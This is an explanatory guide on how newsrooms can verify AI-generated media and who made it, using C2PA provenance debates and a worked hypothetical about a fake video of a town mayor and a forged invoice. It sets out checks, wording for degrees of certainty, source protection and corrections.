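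The scenario is invented, but each step is technically possible. WITNESS broadly supports transparency rules and took part in the work on the EU's code of practice, but it is more worried about what a government could add. Without any change to the C2PA standard, a state could require journalists to register their identities before their work can have verified credentials. WITNESS also warns that checking a file can leave a record of who looked at it.

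C2PA's own assessment of potential harms, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, accepts that governments might abuse the system and that its use "may result in human rights violations". C2PA responds that people should choose whether to include personal details, and that software can redact some sensitive information. The World Privacy Forum objects that the companies building the products may not follow this guidance. Redaction does not cover every kind of statement, and redacted information may still be accessible in some cases.

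The laws also contain safeguards. California's checking tools may not reveal personal information unless the person it concerns has clearly agreed, after being warned that they cannot recall copies already in circulation. Platforms do not have to store or display such information. The EU requires a mark showing that AI was involved but does not require the name of whoever used it. Masnick's headline therefore goes further than the present rules. In the scenario, a badly chosen default setting exposes the filmmaker, and a software company could change that setting without weakening any AI label.

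California's ban on stripping provenance data could still make the filmmaker's position worse. Until now, platforms have sometimes protected people by accident when they removed metadata. Under the new law, the duty to display provenance data does not require platforms to keep personal information, but the separate clause that bans removing digital signatures does not repeat that exception. The law also defines a digital signature as something that identifies the user or organisation vouching for the record. A cautious platform might therefore leave the filmmaker's signed name in place. A court could well read the two clauses together and allow the platform to remove it, but by then the clip might have been online for months.

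Requiring every file to include its maker's name would not solve attribution either. A forger could register under a stolen identity, as the impostor who wrote for Science did with Caroline Williams's name, or use a free model that doesn't sign its output. The filmmaker, who had filled in the form honestly, would be much easier to find than the forger.

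## How a newsroom can establish who is responsible

Watermarks and labels can help a newsroom identify the tool used to make a piece of media, but they seldom identify the person responsible. To establish who that is, reporters have to check the file, the person claiming it and any supporting documents separately.

Suppose Pete's email about the bypass video had been more serious. On Wednesday morning, the day before the council votes, he tells the local paper, the Courier, that he made the video as a paid worker for Ruth Hale, who is running against the mayor. An hour later, an anonymous account sends the paper a leaked invoice, on which a company called Brightlane Media charges Hale's campaign £1,200 for "mayor video". The invoice seems to confirm the confession.

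### When two pieces of evidence count as one

Two pieces of evidence are independent if a lie or mistake behind one would not also have produced the other. Pete could have written the invoice himself, so the Courier's two files may contain the same unsupported story. A badge, a technical document and a portrait from one stranger may all come from one forger. Ten articles that repeat the same spokesman are one source. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a United Nations manual for human rights investigators, lists such circular reporting among the hazards of online evidence.

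How much several pieces of evidence add depends on whether they are independent. As a rough example, suppose the editor gives Pete a one-in-ten chance of being honest. The evidence is his confession, a photograph he sent of himself in a campaign T-shirt, and the invoice. Suppose each item is three times as likely to turn up if his story is true as if it is false. If the items are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, from 1:9 to 27:9, which is a probability of 75%. If one person produced all three, the second and third items add almost nothing, so the odds rise only to about 3:9, or 25%. If any determined liar would have sent the whole set, the probability stays at 10%.

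Several people may vouch for an item while relying on the same source. A campaign volunteer who believes the invoice is real because she saw it on Facebook adds no evidence that it is. For each item, the reporter should ask who could have made it, how it reached the paper and how the person vouching for it knows it is real.

### Seven steps, and what the Courier could print

The indented lines are sentences the paper could publish if it stopped at that step.

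**1. The reporter preserves the files and posts** before contacting Bypass Watch, whose owner might delete the video. For evidence that may go to court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It also recommends saving the video itself and the surrounding comments, noting who collected everything, and hashing each file. The reporter keeps one copy untouched and works on another. She also asks Pete and the anonymous sender for original files instead of screenshots.

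These captures can establish what was online at a given time, and the hash can show that nobody has changed the paper's copy since. But the hash can't show whether a document, such as an invoice, was already forged when the hash was taken. Anyone can also alter a web page on their own screen before capturing it, so a colleague or a public web archive should make a second capture.

> An account called Bypass Watch has posted a video that appears to show the mayor telling a builder that Thursday's vote is settled. The mayor denies it. The Courier has not established whether the video is genuine.

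**2. Write down each claim separately.** Pete has claimed that the video is synthetic, that he made it, that he works for Hale and that her campaign ordered it. The invoice adds a claim about a payment. International prosecutors often separate evidence that a crime happened from "linkage evidence", which connects a particular person to it. A watermark in the video would be evidence that it is synthetic, but only linkage evidence could justify a story about Hale.

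The list proves nothing, and it can mislead if it presents an assumption as fact, so OHCHR advises investigators to label assumptions and unknowns from the start. The Courier shouldn't report that a man claims Hale's campaign ordered the video, even though the report would be accurate, because many readers would remember only that Hale was linked to a fake. The paper can still print only the first sentence.

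**3. Find the earliest known copy.** The reporter searches for still frames from the video and for phrases people used when sharing it. The PolitiFact reporter Loreben Tuquero told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that advanced search on social media can help find out who first posted something and whether they have posted dubious material before. Sometimes the account's profile alone raises suspicion. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* notes that one uploader described themselves as a "Professional in artificial intelligence".

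The time a video was posted can also expose it as fake. CBS News found that a video of soldiers escorting Maduro off an aircraft was posted about 12 hours before the network reported a person in shackles leaving the plane.

The Courier's reporter finds a sharper copy of the mayor's video in a public residents' group, posted at nine on Monday night. OHCHR recommends calling this the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier one or shared it privately. Website owners can backdate their own pages. A platform's timestamp is harder to fake, but some platforms let users edit old posts.

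> The earliest copy the Courier has found appeared in a residents' group on Monday night, the day before Bypass Watch posted the video.

**4. Test the media.** A detector finds an AI company's watermark in the sharper copy. Detectors make mistakes and people can forge or remove watermarks, so the reporter also checks the content. In the video, the mayor quotes a cost estimate that the council's engineers finished at noon on Monday. From then until nine that night, he was at a conference 200 miles away while the builder was in town. The reporter contacts the conference organisers through the venue, and they confirm that the mayor was there.

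Lead Stories used a similar check in *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced* (2026). The picture showed two rows of windows behind the prisoner, but neither the ship nor the plane that carried Maduro had them.

The alibi could be false if the organisers lied, and someone might have altered the figure in a real recording made earlier. The paper should therefore avoid claiming certainty.

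> The video is very probably fake. It contains an AI company's watermark, and the mayor and the builder were 200 miles apart when the conversation would have had to take place.

**5. Test the claimant.** No single check proves that someone made a video, but several can expose an impostor.

| Check | What it can establish | How a forger could pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Live challenge through a known official channel | The person controls that account or mailbox now | Break into the account, or send the reporter to a lookalike address |
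| Original files | The person had a better or earlier copy than the public | Get the files from the real maker, or have AI produce convincing drafts |
| Identity documents | A name, if the issuer confirms it | Use a stolen document, or alter a face on a video call |
| Payment records | Money moved between two accounts | Alter a screenshot, or use an account in a false name |
| Domain and account history | When someone registered a website or opened an account | Buy an old account or an expired web address |
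| A person the reporter found independently | What that person knows about the claimant's role | Guess whom the reporter will ring and mislead them first |

The golden rule in Nieman Lab's *A look inside the BBC's verification hub* (2012) is to get whoever posted the material on the phone. The Courier calls the owner of Bypass Watch and gives her a word to send from the account, which she does. She explains that she copied the video from the residents' group, so the call has identified a publisher but not the maker.

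Pete does worse. The reporter offers to send a harmless-looking message to his campaign mailbox, containing a word for him to read back, but he replies that the campaign has locked him out. His "original" is the blurrier version from Bypass Watch, although the maker should have a copy at least as good as the one in the residents' group. He also refuses a video call. A frightened campaign worker who had deleted his files might behave the same way, so the paper cannot call him a liar, but a stranger could have sent everything he has shown it.

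> The owner of Bypass Watch says she copied the video from a residents' group. The Courier has not established who made it.

**6. Seek records from an independent party.** The best records come from someone who made them before the dispute and has no stake in it. The public companies register lists the invoice's company number under a bakery that closed years ago. Domain records show someone registered Brightlane's web address on Tuesday evening, after the video had begun to spread. The reporter finds a former campaign treasurer through an old spending return, not through Pete or Hale. The treasurer says the campaign put an order number on every bill, and this invoice has none.

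Hale's accountant also lets the reporter read the campaign's bank statements, which show no payment to Brightlane. This is weaker evidence, because Hale has an interest in the result and someone else could have paid, as when Steve Kramer paid the magician from an account in his father's name. Together, these checks leave little reason to believe the invoice, though they do not show who forged it. The mayor would have gained if people had blamed Hale, but a motive is not evidence that he or his supporters did it.

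> The Courier has found no evidence that Ruth Hale's campaign was involved. An invoice that appeared to connect the campaign to the video has the company number of a closed bakery.

**7. Decide what to publish.** Associated Press rules (2024) require reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story may portray negatively, and to give them reasonable time to respond. The vote is a day away, so the Courier has time to give Hale hours to answer, and allowing only minutes would not be reasonable.

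The false video is worth reporting because voters have seen it. Pete's accusation and the invoice have so far reached only the newsroom, so printing them, even to deny them, would spread a smear. The editor can keep the sentence about the invoice ready in case the document appears elsewhere.

> A video of the mayor discussing the bypass vote is very probably fake. The Courier has not established who made it.

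### How existing rules treat doubt

OHCHR's manual for investigations that may end in court is thorough about preserving and verifying files. It is less demanding about authorship, which OHCHR does not generally consider critical to authenticating an online item. This makes sense for footage of an air strike, since investigators may be able to confirm the place and time without knowing who filmed it. In a layered impersonation, people are lying about authorship, so a newsroom has to investigate it. OHCHR also tells investigators not to use a false identity to get information from someone, so the Courier's reporter should not pose as a Hale supporter to trap Pete.

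WITNESS (2025) explains that detection tools are highly accurate when one person speaks straight to the camera with clear sound, but that most manipulated media is messier. Poor footage, several layers of manipulation and unfamiliar languages all make the tools less effective. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a 2026 review, describes newsroom verification as combining checks on the first post, the source, the metadata and the wider context, with the detector's score as only one part.

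Newsrooms disagree about what to do when doubts remain. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* tells Associated Press journalists not to use material if they have any doubt about its authenticity. The BBC has been more permissive. iMediaEthics' *BBC to Flag User-Generated Content it can't 'Fully Authenticate'* describes an on-air caution that some footage could not be fully authenticated but was "believed to be genuine".

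According to Radio Free's commentary *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolas Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026), The New York Times declined to print two unverified pictures of Maduro in January 2026 but made an exception for one that President Trump had posted. Its editors reasoned that Trump's endorsement was news even if the picture was fake.

The Associated Press rule is the safest when a picture is the evidence for a story. The BBC's caution suits important footage that has passed most checks, but some viewers will miss it. The Times's reasoning works only when the posting is itself the story. If the mayor held up the Brightlane invoice at the council meeting, the Courier would have to report that he did, and should put its own findings in the same sentence.

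### "Made with", "posted by", "claimed by" and "attributed to"

Each of these phrases answers a different question, and an editor who swaps them can turn a sound finding into a false accusation.

- **Made with** names a tool. It needs a watermark or a signed record, and "made or edited with" is safer if the tool could have altered a real recording.
- **Posted by** names an account. The paper should add a person's name only if it has evidence of who controls the account.
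- **Claimed by** reports a statement and does not endorse it. In a check on a fake picture of Maduro, Full Fact wrote that an X account "claimed it created the photo using AI", and called that account's copy the earliest it "could find online".
- **Attributed to** reports a conclusion, so the sentence should also state who reached it and on what evidence.

Reporters also need consistent words for how sure they are. GIJN writes that the goal in judging suspected deepfakes has shifted from definitive identification to assessing probability. This scale would suit a small paper:

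| Wording | When to use it |
|---|---|
| "The Courier has confirmed" | At least two independent kinds of evidence agree, and nothing credible contradicts them |
| "Very probably" | Independent evidence agrees, but an unlikely alternative remains |
| "Probably" | The evidence favours one explanation, but another is realistic |
| "The Courier could not confirm" | The evidence is thin or conflicting |
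| "The Courier found no evidence" | Reporters looked where evidence should be, and the story explains where |
| "False" | Reliable evidence contradicts the claim |

CBS News used two of these levels in its report on Maduro. It described one picture as "likely edited or generated using Google AI". Two detectors gave inconsistent results for another picture, and CBS reported that it could not confirm that picture was legitimate. Lead Stories also set a good example by claiming in its headline only that nobody could trace the picture to official channels.

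### Protecting a source who is telling the truth

Several of these checks could expose an honest source. If Pete worked for Hale, calling the campaign to ask whether it employed him would reveal that he had talked to the press. Even the message to his mailbox could leave a trace, so the reporter needed his agreement. She could instead ask him for details that only staff would know, then check them with a former employee without mentioning him.

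The Associated Press allows anonymous material only if it is vital information rather than opinion, the agency cannot get it another way, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know who the source is and keep the name confidential. Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the agency routinely wants more than one independent source. These rules would have kept a newsroom from publishing the food-delivery whistleblower's claims, since he would not give a reporter his name. They help less against a convincing false identity, because the manager may see only the forged documents that fooled the reporter.

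Barrett urges staff not to put sensitive information into AI tools, and the same caution applies to uploading confidential files to online detectors. If a story depends on documents, the Associated Press requires the reporter to explain, as far as possible, how they were obtained. The explanation should leave out details that would point to the source.

A source also needs a way to verify the reporter's identity. RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026) reports that deepfakes targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. A newsroom can list its reporters' contact details on its website and let sources call back through the switchboard.

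### Correcting the right layer

The Associated Press requires staff to label a correction as a correction and bans softer words such as "clarifies". It corrects errors on every platform where it published them, and asks subscribers that used the mistaken information to carry the correction. Staff who delete an incorrect social media post must acknowledge the deletion.

A correction about attribution should also specify which connection was wrong. Some updates after the Velvet Sundown hoax failed to do this. If the Courier had printed Pete's claim, it could write:

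> Correction: In an earlier version of this article, the Courier reported that a man who says he made the video worked on Ruth Hale's campaign. The Courier had not confirmed this and has found no evidence that he worked there.

The editor should put the note at the top of the original article, change the headline if it repeats the mistake, and write to any outlet that copied the story.

### What a small newsroom can afford

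One reporter could do most of the Courier's checks in a day, using a phone, a search engine and public registers. But a weekly paper with two reporters may not be able to spare a day. Visual investigations are also getting harder because of AI manipulation, shrinking access to footage and rising costs, according to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Newsrooms can get some help for free. The EBU lists several public detectors and recommends them for a first check that still needs traditional verification. Meta's detector accepts videos only up to 50 MB. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, published in March 2026, notes that most verification tools require technical expertise and describes an assistant that combines several of them in a browser extension with more than 140,000 active users. For harder cases, WITNESS runs the Deepfakes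 Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. WITNESS set it up in 2023 after partners around the world kept reporting that they lacked reliable tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*.

A small newspaper can also save time by doing the quick, decisive checks first. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Use of Social Media Content in Broadcasting* (2020), a short New Zealand checklist, asks whether the broadcaster has contacted the source to confirm where or how they created or obtained the material. A reporter should ask a claimant the same thing, and ask him to demonstrate control, before spending hours on his documents. If he fails and the story depends on him, the newspaper can drop it.

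Newsrooms can also share the work. Public broadcasters already exchange eyewitness footage under common guidelines (EBU, 2020). But a check shared by ten papers is still only one check, and each paper should tell its readers who did it.

### Do the checks work?

No known study has measured how often a full procedure like this identifies the right person. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes the nearest experiment, a role-playing exercise in which 24 American journalists handled invented breaking news. They chose how to verify videos and could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists. The researchers warn that a detector's mistakes can lead journalists to publish false material or dismiss real footage. The exercise was small and did not test how journalists judge people who claim to have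 made a video.

Documented hoaxes show that checks can expose an impostor. Public links contradicted Frelon, and requests for records and colleagues helped expose Blanchard and the delivery whistleblower. But nobody can calculate from these cases how often such checks succeed, because an impostor who passed every check would not appear in any list of hoaxes.

Good rules also fail when people don't follow them. In 2022, the Associated Press relied on an anonymous source when it wrongly reported that Russian missiles had hit Poland. MTSU's *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile strike error* recounts that staff briefly discussed in internal messages whether they needed a second source. The agency issued a formal correction the next day.

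A better trial would send reporters a mix of honest sources and impostors, set a deadline, and count how many of each they accepted. Without the honest sources, a newsroom could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone.
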